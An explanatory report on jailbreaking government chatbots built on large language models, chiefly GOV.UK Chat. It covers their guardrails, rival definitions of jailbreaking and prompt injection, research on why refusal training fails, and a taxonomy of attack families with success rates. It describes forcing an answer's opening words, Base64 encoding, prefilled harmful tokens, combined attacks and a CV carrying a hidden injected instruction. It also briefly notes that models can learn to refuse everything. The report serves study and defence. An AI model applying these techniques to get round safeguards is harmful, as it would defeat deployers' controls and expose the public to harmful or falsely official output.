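# Jailbreaking of government chatbots built on large language models: what it is and why deployed systems remain exposed

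## How a government chatbot answers a question

A government chatbot is a service on a public body's website or app that answers questions about taxes, benefits, licences and other official business in ordinary language. Earlier chatbots mostly matched keywords to replies that staff had written in advance. Newer ones generate each reply with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes piece by piece, choosing each piece by its probability given the text so far. LLMs appeal to public bodies because they can handle questions nobody anticipated. They can also produce a great deal of text that has nothing to do with government, and some people try to make them do so, which is commonly called jailbreaking.

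GOV.UK Chat, a UK government chatbot, is unusually well documented. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it and has published design notes, pilot results and an account of the risks.

### The developer and the deployer

The developer of a chatbot of this kind trains the model, and the deployer, here a public body, builds a service on it. For GOV.UK Chat, the developer is Anthropic, a US company that makes the Claude models, and the deployer is the Government Digital Service (GDS). According to the GDS privacy notice *GOV.UK Chat*, Anthropic trains the model separately, and the model runs on Amazon's cloud in accounts that GDS controls, so Anthropic has no access to the questions or the material used to answer them. GDS does no training, so the model's general abilities and whatever it has learned to refuse come from Anthropic, while GDS provides the instructions,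 documents and surrounding checks.

In a comment on the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a reader asked why the team had not hosted an open model itself. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had tested open-source models and chosen the option with the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. Lloyd's written answer to Parliament, *Electronic Government* (2025), gave a longer list of criteria: performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards. Using an open model would have given GDS control over the hosting, but another organisation would still have trained the model.

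The model also needs little built-in knowledge of British administration, because the service uses it to restate current guidance clearly. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages and they change constantly, so anything a model memorised in training would soon go out of date. An archived case study, also titled Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, gives this as the reason for preferring retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to further training on government text. RAG means finding relevant passages in a trusted collection and giving them to the model to answer from. When a department publishes or updates a page, GDS's search index receives the new text, and the model does not need retraining.

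The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, put more than 22,000 artificially generated citizens' questions to leading general-purpose chatbots and compared the responses with official GOV.UK answers. The results raised doubts about whether people can rely on such chatbots for facts about public services.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone types "How do I apply for a UTR?" into the GOV.UK app. A UTR is a unique taxpayer reference, the number the UK tax authority uses to identify a taxpayer. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the chatbot's algorithmic transparency record of October 2025, uses this question as its example and describes much of what happens next.

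First, software that doesn't use AI checks the raw text of the question for patterns typical of personal data. A string with an @ in the middle is probably an email address, and sixteen digits in a row are probably a bank card number. If anything matches, the system rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise it saves the question in a database and passes it on. The check is predictable and takes little computing power, but it only catches data with a recognisable format, and the Government Digital Service acknowledges that some personal details may get past it.

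The next step is a guardrail, a separate check on the user's question (an input guardrail) or on the model's answer (an output guardrail). According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the input guardrail sends the question to an LLM only to determine whether it is a jailbreak attempt. The LLM returns a pass or a fail, and a request about a tax number should pass.

A question router also uses an LLM to sort questions by what the user wants and select one of a fixed set of response strategies. "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. A request for personal advice gets a reply that points the user somewhere more suitable, and a genuine question about guidance goes forward for an answer. GDS also wants the router to keep harmful or irrelevant requests from reaching the answering stage, so it is partly a safety measure. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat*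 (2026) covers both the router and the input guardrail but doesn't give their order. The order makes no difference for the UTR question, since both let it through.

GDS prepares the site's pages before the chatbot can retrieve anything from them. A filter takes the roughly 700,000 pages and removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that suit a chatbot badly. About 100,000 pages remain, though the number changes daily and the launch announcement, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), gives a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance. Software then splits each page into chunks, which the project's technical notes, *govuk-chat*, define as roughly one heading and the text beneath it. This produces about 700,000 chunks, which matches the number of pages on the whole site only by coincidence.

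A second, smaller model, Amazon's Titan, converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Titan converts the UTR question in the same way, and the search returns the chunks with the most similar vectors. Someone who asks for "the tax number for self-employed people" can therefore reach the right page without knowing the abbreviation. A further step reorders the results using a weight for each document type, so that current guidance ranks above, for example, an old announcement. This stage produces a short set of passages from GOV.UK.

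The Claude model drafts an answer only at this stage, and lists the chunks it draws on. It first reads the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. These include instructions to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK style. The model also receives the user's question and the retrieved chunks, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. The user's earlier messages in the same chat supply context, as GDS explains to users in *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). If the guidance covers only part of a question, the system is designed to give a partial answer.

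GDS also gives the model a written instruction to ignore what it learned in training. The model cannot literally comply, because its ability to write English comes from that training, and everything else it learned is still there too. When a reader of Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) asked how the team kept the model to GOV.UK content, Matthew Gregory, then lead data scientist on the project, replied that careful prompting had ensured that the system relied "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

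Before the user sees the draft, an output guardrail sends it to an LLM with a numbered list of things to exclude, including personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The LLM returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft has broken, and the system releases the answer only on an all-clear. The design note *Output guardrails* (2024) records that GDS decided to add this check in July 2024, after red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt.

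The user then sees a short explanation of how to apply for a UTR, links to the GOV.UK pages it is based on, and a reminder to check them. In the pilots the whole sequence took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS has considered showing the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but that would mean redesigning some of the guardrails.

An LLM screens the user's question, routes it, writes the reply and checks the reply before the user sees it. The October 2025 record lists only one LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing, writing and guardrails. Most of the safeguards around the model that writes the reply are themselves LLM calls.

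GOV.UK Chat does not make decisions or take actions for the user. It cannot search outside websites, and it has no access to the services that other departments run or to the data people enter when they apply for a passport.

### From prototype to public service

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It ran three rounds of internal testing, including a red-teaming exercise with colleagues from across government, then a trial with a dozen users and another with 1,000 invited users. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful. GDS judged the answers not yet accurate enough for GOV.UK, and it found that some users dismissed the warnings about errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

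In February 2024 the Government Digital Service (GDS) decided to develop the prototype for a public pilot. Under the plan in *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024), OpenAI would still supply the model. The pilot began on the web in November 2024, and GDS's blog shows that the chatbot introduced itself as a source of information about business and trade. In the pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. GDS found that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer when a question was merely vague, so it added the ability to ask the user for clarification.

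By July 2025 the service had changed suppliers. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) describes Claude models composing the answers on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosting AI models. The second public pilot put the chatbot inside a test version of the GOV.UK app for iPhones, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dates this pilot to October 2025. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest figure, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in March 2026. GDS also reported that its guardrails had stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts it counted across the two pilots.

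GDS opened the chatbot to users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, to see how it performed in real conditions, and announced it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot before the announcement.

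### Availability in December 2026, and an American counterpart

GOV.UK Chat is now available to users of the GOV.UK app, which the government offers in England and Wales only. According to *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), users sign in, opt in to the chatbot and then go through three introductory screens, one with a warning that AI can make mistakes. The app is still in beta, and GDS's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still calls the chatbot experimental. There is also a web version, which *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes as a tool for departments' own testing. In March 2026, GDS planned to start testing ways to bring the chatbot to the GOV.UK website later that year.

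The service runs on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. The October 2025 record lists Claude Sonnet 4, while GDS's 2026 posts mention only Claude or Anthropic models. GDS built the system so that it could switch to new models as they came out, so the live model may well be newer than Sonnet 4. Test results for one version of the chatbot therefore can't be assumed to apply to the next.

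The United States has adopted a similar design on a larger scale. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a site that opens with a chat box and answers questions about federal services. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reports that a White House design team built it, that the General Services Administration operates it and that it uses two commercial model families, Grok and Google's Gemini. As in Britain, the models come from outside developers, and the answers are based on official websites and link to their sources. America.gov also declines some requests, including some for financial, tax or legal advice. Soon after the launch, it began to decline some political questions too, having earlier answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

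The American site is more open because it requires no account and lets users upload PDF documents and ask about them (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). These uploads give outside text another way into the model.

Both governments plan to go beyond answering questions. According to America.gov, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals on the site in 2027. The Government Digital Service (GDS) roadmap schedules "agentic answers" for March 2027, when the model will work through a question in repeated steps. This will use a new architecture to which GDS can add capabilities over time.

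## What counts as jailbreaking

GDS's count of 508 blocked jailbreak attempts depends on how a jailbreak attempt is defined, and researchers don't agree on a definition. Their definitions give different weight to the user's intent, the method and the resulting text, so the same conversation can count as a jailbreak in one study and as ordinary use in another.

### Four definitions

In November 2024, as the first public pilot began, the Government Digital Service described jailbreaking as deliberate manipulation of LLMs into producing "inappropriate or harmful content, often for malicious purposes". The manipulation must be deliberate but need not be malicious, so the definition includes people who do it for fun.

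According to the same post, a typical user was highly unlikely to see such content, because only people who want the technology to misbehave would produce it. The definition doesn't support that claim. If jailbreaking has to be deliberate, ordinary users never do it, but an innocent question might still produce harmful text, and how often that happens has to be tested.

In its transparency record of October 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) defines jailbreaking much more broadly, as a user eliciting output that is "outside its intended use", and adds that this "generally" follows intentional action. This definition no longer requires manipulation or harm, so getting a sonnet from a service meant to restate government guidance would count. The word "generally" also allows for accidents, which the 2024 wording ruled out. GDS hadn't necessarily changed its mind, since it wrote the 2024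 post to introduce a pilot to the public and the later passage to list risks. A list of risks has good reason to be broad, because GDS has to answer for a bad output whatever caused it.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed British adults who regularly use chatbots such as ChatGPT. They define jailbreaking as "attempting to overcome built-in limitations of a system". They call this definition outcome-oriented, which is odd because it includes attempts that fail.

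Grosse and Ebert's questionnaire was narrower than their definition. They asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, and then whether the respondent had tried to get the refused output anyway. Someone who tricked the model with their first message would fit the definition but have no refusal to report. Grosse and Ebert asked indirectly because people may jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it as jailbreaking. One respondent, for example, was writing a book that included a gory scene. The researchers wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most of these cases better.

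Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied more than two million logged conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They count any conversation that results in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content as a jailbreak, "regardless of user intent", because intent is hard to measure in real-world data and the potential for harm depends on the output.

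In practice, they sorted the conversations by a different rule. Software scored the user's and the chatbot's text for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.5. If both were toxic, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak. If only the user's text was toxic, it counted as an unsuccessful one, a category that makes no sense under a definition based on results. Everything else counted as normal, including an innocent question that received a toxic reply, which the stated definition would count as a jailbreak. Requiring toxic language from the user makes intent part of the test again, with toxicity as a rough proxy. The scoring may also miss serious cases, since such software looks mainly for abusive language, and instructions for making a weapon can be polite.

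Each research team defined jailbreaking by what its data could show. Grosse and Ebert could ask people about their motives but had no conversations to read, while Creo and colleagues had only conversations.

### Five cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to five invented cases, leaving aside how the researchers sorted their data.

| Case | Deliberate manipulation into harmful content | Output outside the intended use | Attempt to overcome built-in limits | Harmful result, whatever the intent |
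|---|---|---|---|---|
| A role-play gets a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user asks a tax chatbot for a poem and gets one | No | Yes | Only if the user is pushing against a known limit | No |
| A user tries to trick a chatbot into writing abuse, and it refuses | Arguably | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary question gets an answer that recommends something illegal | No | Arguably | No | Yes |
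| A user rewords a harmless question after a mistaken refusal and gets an answer | No | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree only on the role-play case, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character who would give the forbidden instructions. All of them count this as jailbreaking because the user intends to get around a restriction, uses a trick to do it, and obtains something dangerous.

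The poem involves no trick and does no harm. It counts under the 2024 wording only if a harmless poem is "inappropriate", which stretches the word. Under Grosse and Ebert's definition, whether it counts depends on what the user knows, because someone unaware that the chatbot is restricted to tax isn't trying to overcome anything. Someone who keeps asking after a refusal is trying to overcome the restriction.

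The failed trick exposes an ambiguity in GDS's 2024 post about whether a jailbreak has to succeed. The post's wording, "deliberately pursuing ways to manipulate" a model, covers people who try and fail. But the post also warns that jailbreaking GOV.UK Chat "remains a possibility", which suggests that jailbreaking means succeeding, since nobody doubted that people could try.

As an example of illegal advice, a café owner who wants to follow the law might ask a chatbot how to pay a weekend helper and be told that the simplest way is to keep the wages off the books. Creo and colleagues' definition covers this case, but the two that require a deliberate act exclude it. It is unclear whether the 2025 wording covers it. The answer is outside the chatbot's intended use, but the Government Digital Service lists inaccurate responses as a separate risk and could reasonably classify the answer as inaccurate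 instead.

In the last case, someone might ask how to report a neighbour's benefit fraud. A guardrail reacts to the word "fraud", but the user rewords the question and gets the correct guidance. Only Grosse and Ebert would count this as jailbreaking. In a similar case from their survey, a respondent knew that the chatbot had misread the input and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". Because the survey's total includes such cases, it is a poor measure of hostile use.

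### Prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people were using the term when they meant jailbreaking. In Willison's definitions, which Maxime quotes in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model, and it requires the application to join untrusted text to a prompt its developer wrote. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

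The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes prompt injection in much the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post, David C traces the problem to developers who put their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt and assume the model will keep them apart. In his example, a recruitment system uses an LLM to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This is indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has access to the system.

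The recruiter who runs the system is the victim here, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker. GOV.UK Chat has little exposure to indirect attacks because it retrieves only government-published pages, and an outsider would have to get text onto one of them. On America.gov, a PDF written by someone else could bring hidden instructions into a conversation without the user's knowledge.

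Direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking, and the standard references disagree about how the two are related. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks in LLM applications, treats jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison called this classification a mistake when an earlier report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, used it.

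The current edition, NIST (2025), starts from a broader category, the direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user. A jailbreak is an attack of this kind "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". This definition requires intent but not success. The category also includes direct prompt injection, in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt, and the same message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

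The model behind GOV.UK Chat reads GDS's system prompt before every question it answers, so a user may be trying to break a rule set by either Anthropic or GDS. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests for instructions for making a weapon. Claude would normally write a poem if asked, and only GDS's instruction to stick to GOV.UK guidance prevents it. By Willison's definitions, a trick that gets a poem out of GOV.UK Chat can't be a jailbreak, since it defeats no safety filter in the model. NIST's definition would include it, because the restrictions can come from the developer or the deployer. NIST's approach is more useful for a public body, whose users see one chatbot and have no reason to care which organisation wrote which rule.

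OWASP has also moved away from requiring intent. In its older *LLM01* text, prompt injection occurs when "an attacker manipulates" a model. In the 2025 edition, as summarised in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, it occurs whenever a user's prompt alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. GDS made a similar change between its 2024 post and its 2025 record. The latest edition, OWASP (2026), published in August, still ranks prompt injection first and, according to Akamai, a cloud and security company, defines its attack surface more broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

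### Errors and leaked instructions

A chatbot can make an error, such as giving the wrong deadline for a tax return, without anyone trying to cause it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* sets out OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists, both of which separate misinformation from prompt injection. The Government Digital Service also tests for the two problems separately. It measures accuracy by comparing the chatbot's answers with "ideal" answers to a set of sample questions, and uses red teaming to find weaknesses that an attacker could use. A good score on the sample questions is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves when someone is trying to break it.

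A useful test for separating jailbreaks from ordinary errors is to ask what the chatbot should have done. It should have given a better answer to the question about the tax return, but it should have refused the request for weapon instructions. The test doesn't sort every case, because a user can also set out to obtain a false statement. If a user talks the chatbot into announcing that the government has abolished a tax, the answer is inaccurate, but the user got it by attacking the system.

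Some users try to get a model to reveal its system prompt. NIST treats this as an attack on privacy, although many jailbreaking techniques also work for it. OWASP's older text gave it as an example of prompt injection. The 2025 list made it a separate risk, "system prompt leakage", and the 2026 list replaced that with a broader heading, "hidden context exposure".

OWASP also argues that a leaked system prompt isn't the real danger. Deployers shouldn't treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, and an attacker can work out many of its rules anyway by trying different inputs and watching the replies. A leak does serious damage when the prompt contains something that should never have been there, such as a password. Much of what GOV.UK Chat adds to the prompt is text from published web pages, so a leak would reveal little that isn't already public. If a deployer has told the model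 to keep its instructions private, a user who extracts them has broken one of the deployer's rules, so the extraction is also a jailbreak.

### Why a public body forbids more than a developer does

Anthropic sells Claude for many uses, including fiction, political analysis and legal research, so Claude's refusals have to concentrate on material that would be harmful almost anywhere. A public body has a narrow task and can treat most of what the model is able to write as prohibited. The Government Digital Service (GDS), for example, bans political rhetoric, and it reports in the 2025 record that the output guardrail also filters answers for advice and for language, tone and quality outside its tolerance.

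A limerick that makes fun of the chancellor would be unremarkable from a general-purpose chatbot, but on GOV.UK it would look as though a government service were taking sides, and British civil servants have to be politically impartial. An opinion in the chancellor's favour would be just as bad. America.gov has the same problem with questions about elections, where even a plain factual answer can be politically awkward for the government that publishes it.

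Legal advice is a problem for a different reason. It applies the law to one person's circumstances, which the chatbot may know only from a sentence or two, whereas GOV.UK guidance explains what the law requires in general. Some questions involve both. A self-employed person who asks whether they can claim for a home office is asking about the published rules and their own tax return. A deployer has to decide how far the chatbot should go, and any limit it sets will misclassify some requests.

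A jailbreak can also produce statements that seem official. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat doesn't replace official advice, but its answers carry the GOV.UK name, which some early testers trusted more than the warnings about errors. A promise of a tax refund for every reader would just look silly coming from an ordinary chatbot, but from GOV.UK Chat it could pass for government policy. The model's training may give it no reason to refuse, because the wording is harmless by a developer's standards.

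### The working definition

In this report, a jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets an LLM or a chatbot built on one to produce something its developer or deployer meant it to refuse. If the chatbot refuses, the input is an attempted jailbreak.

The definition leaves out intent because the software that has to stop a jailbreak can't detect it. A guardrail processes text, and a novelist and a poisoner can type the same sentence. Under this definition, the café owner who received illegal advice jailbroke the chatbot by accident, since GDS meant the system to withhold such advice. Most people wouldn't use the word that way, but the same output guardrail has to catch the answer whether or not anyone was trying to provoke it. Where motive matters, it is useful to distinguish typical users, who want the service the chatbot offers, from adversarial users, who want to make it misbehave.

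Getting GOV.UK Chat to write the poem counts as jailbreaking because GDS restricts the chatbot to government guidance, but it wouldn't count if the deployer allowed poems. Rewording the question about benefit fraud isn't jailbreaking, since nobody meant the chatbot to refuse that question. The guardrail produced a false positive, meaning that it blocked a harmless question or answer.

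## How models learn to refuse and why refusal can fail

What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the model's developer or deployer meant it to refuse. Developers teach refusal late in training, after the model has learned most of what it knows, and this order causes many of refusal's weaknesses.

### How a model learns to refuse

The developer first trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This involves running a vast amount of text through the model and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A model that learns to predict chemistry textbooks well also learns some chemistry, and it learns about insults, fraud and party political speeches in the same way. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse requests.

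In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google. The Llama model produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma model 85.4%. The finished versions of the same models did so 0% and 2.1% of the time.

Developers usually use two kinds of further training to make a model follow instructions. They use the same methods for refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of them refusals. In preference training, it learns from judgements about which answers are better, often by writing its own answers and receiving a score for each. Both methods change how probable each continuation is, so that after a request for a poison "I cannot"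 becomes very likely and the recipe very unlikely, but they don't remove what the model knows about poisons.

Qi and colleagues also trained the finished Llama 2 model further on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six small updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. A hundred examples can't teach a model much about the eleven categories of harm in the test, so it must have had most of that knowledge already. Someone typing into GOV.UK Chat can't retrain Claude, but a jailbreak aims for the same result by supplying a context that makes the unwanted answer probable again.

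### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first systematic account of why this training fails, based on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. It proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A model's objectives can conflict because developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Most requests have an answer that meets all three aims, but an attacker can write a request that has none. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with words that would make a refusal read very oddly. This instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. Once the model has written the opening, text prediction favours continuing the answer over refusing.

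Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red teaming. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when told to start its answer with an opening of this kind, 6% when told to start with a neutral greeting, and 3% when given the requests alone. Claude v1.3 refused every time.

Claude resisted all the role-play attacks in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless request written in the same role-play format. This training left Claude open to other attacks. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks worked on Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

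Wei and colleagues argued that a bigger model wouldn't solve the problem. GPT-4's training method rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for moving too far from the base model's probabilities, so the objective itself included some trade-off between safety and plausible text.

Developers have since trained models to reason before answering, which gives the models a chance to detect the conflict first. In deliberative alignment, which *STAR-1* (2025) adapts for smaller training sets, the model works through the relevant safety policies before writing its reply. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the original version started with a reasoning model that had no safety training, gave it written policies for each category of request, and collected the reasoning it produced. Training on that reasoning taught the model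 to apply the policies, and the method outperformed earlier ones. Some unsafe behaviour remains, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model.

Reasoning may also have less effect on refusal than it seems to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. It predicted whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would score 50%). After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely changed whether the model refused.

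Ri and colleagues then compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same verdict either way. Where reasoning changed the verdict, it made a model better at refusing harmful requests or better at answering harmless ones, but never both. Deciding early may be reasonable, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. A larger commercial model might also behave differently. Still, seeing a model reason carefully is poor evidence that the reasoning determined its answer.

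### Mismatched generalisation

A model's first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than its refusal training does. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its refusal training didn't include, and it may fail to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful requests. It was more exposed to this attack than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests, and 91% of its replies were too muddled to classify.

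On this account, refusal training has to cover each new language, format or skill that a model acquires. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't flag a message it can't decode. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record lists the same Claude model for writing answers and for guardrails, which at least avoids that mismatch.

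Developers now train models against a wider range of attacks by using other models to generate them. Covering every combination of techniques is still difficult, since thirty techniques make 435 pairs. In the 2023 tests, the strongest attacks were combinations, one of which succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) showed that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, so the mismatch was still present.

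Both explanations are still hypotheses, though well supported. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

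Refusals tend to start the same way. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, the finished Llama 2 model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues found that these openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. When they made the Llama base model, which had no refusal training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because the natural continuation of such an opening is the rest of a refusal.

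Training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor hasn't changed. The model then looks safe in ordinary testing. To see what happens after the opening, Qi and colleagues wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves and let the finished Llama 2 model continue. It produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57.0% of the time when they supplied forty.

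The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example answers don't start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In preference training, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on synthetic versions of the missing examples. The training used 256 harmful requests, and in half the cases the answer began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. When the model's answer was started for it with five harmful tokens, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the forbidden output) fell from 42.1% before the training to 2.8% after it. Against text strings that software had optimised to defeat the model, the rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The training also made the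 model slightly less useful on ordinary tasks.

Later methods also try to suppress harmful text deeper into an answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard form of preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) intervenes while the model is writing. Even deep into a harmful answer, the model's internal state carries a signal that the text is harmful, but the signal is clear only when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The method inserts this marker and uses the signal to bring back the refusal.

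Users of GOV.UK Chat can't write the start of Claude's answer themselves, because the app accepts only their messages. But they can ask Claude to begin with particular words, which is the attack that Wei and colleagues tested. Shallow refusal helps explain why this attack can work.

### Instructions and user text in one stream

Claude receives all its input on GOV.UK Chat, from the system prompt to the user's latest message, as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model gives some parts more authority than others only because it learned to in training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its time to a computer that runs every program with the full privileges of the operating system, and proposed training models to rank instructions by their source.

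*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current version of this ranking. The provider's rules come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages, and text from tools such as a search engine. In principle, the model starts with every possible answer and keeps only those that satisfy the highest-ranking source. It then moves down the list, keeping the answers that also satisfy the next source and ignoring any instruction that none of the remaining answers satisfy.

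Under the rule, a tax chatbot instructed to restate official guidance would give a shorter answer if a user asked for one, because a short answer can still be faithful to the guidance. It would refuse to write a limerick about the chancellor, because the limerick would not restate official guidance.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking more reliably. For each exercise they set a simple rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model with no safety training then wrote a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it, and revised it based on the result. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward for keeping to the rule. The exercises also included harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because a model can otherwise score well by refusing everything. When the model was trained without those requests, its helpfulness score on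 safety-related conversations was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. When a second model also checked the answers, they succeeded on 7.1%.

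Retraining slightly lowered the model's score on a measure of user preference, and it didn't remove the weakness. When the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate rose steadily during training. The rules in these exercises were much simpler than a ban on political rhetoric, which no short program can check.

Real applications have more layers than OpenAI's four. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, adding settings for individual users, so a model must learn which source takes priority in each of ten pairs. Models with this sort of training can still follow the user's request when it conflicts with the system prompt. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), this can happen because the model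 gives too much internal weight to the request.

### The main families of attack

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families and recorded how often people used them. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model for Italian and English. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the students' 1,364 conversations (13.6%).

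| Family | What the attacker does | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story, a game or research | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets the model aims that clash with refusing | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, flattery, urgency or threats | 18.3% | 14.4% |
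| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the wording of the request | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority over the model | 7.3% | 11.0% |

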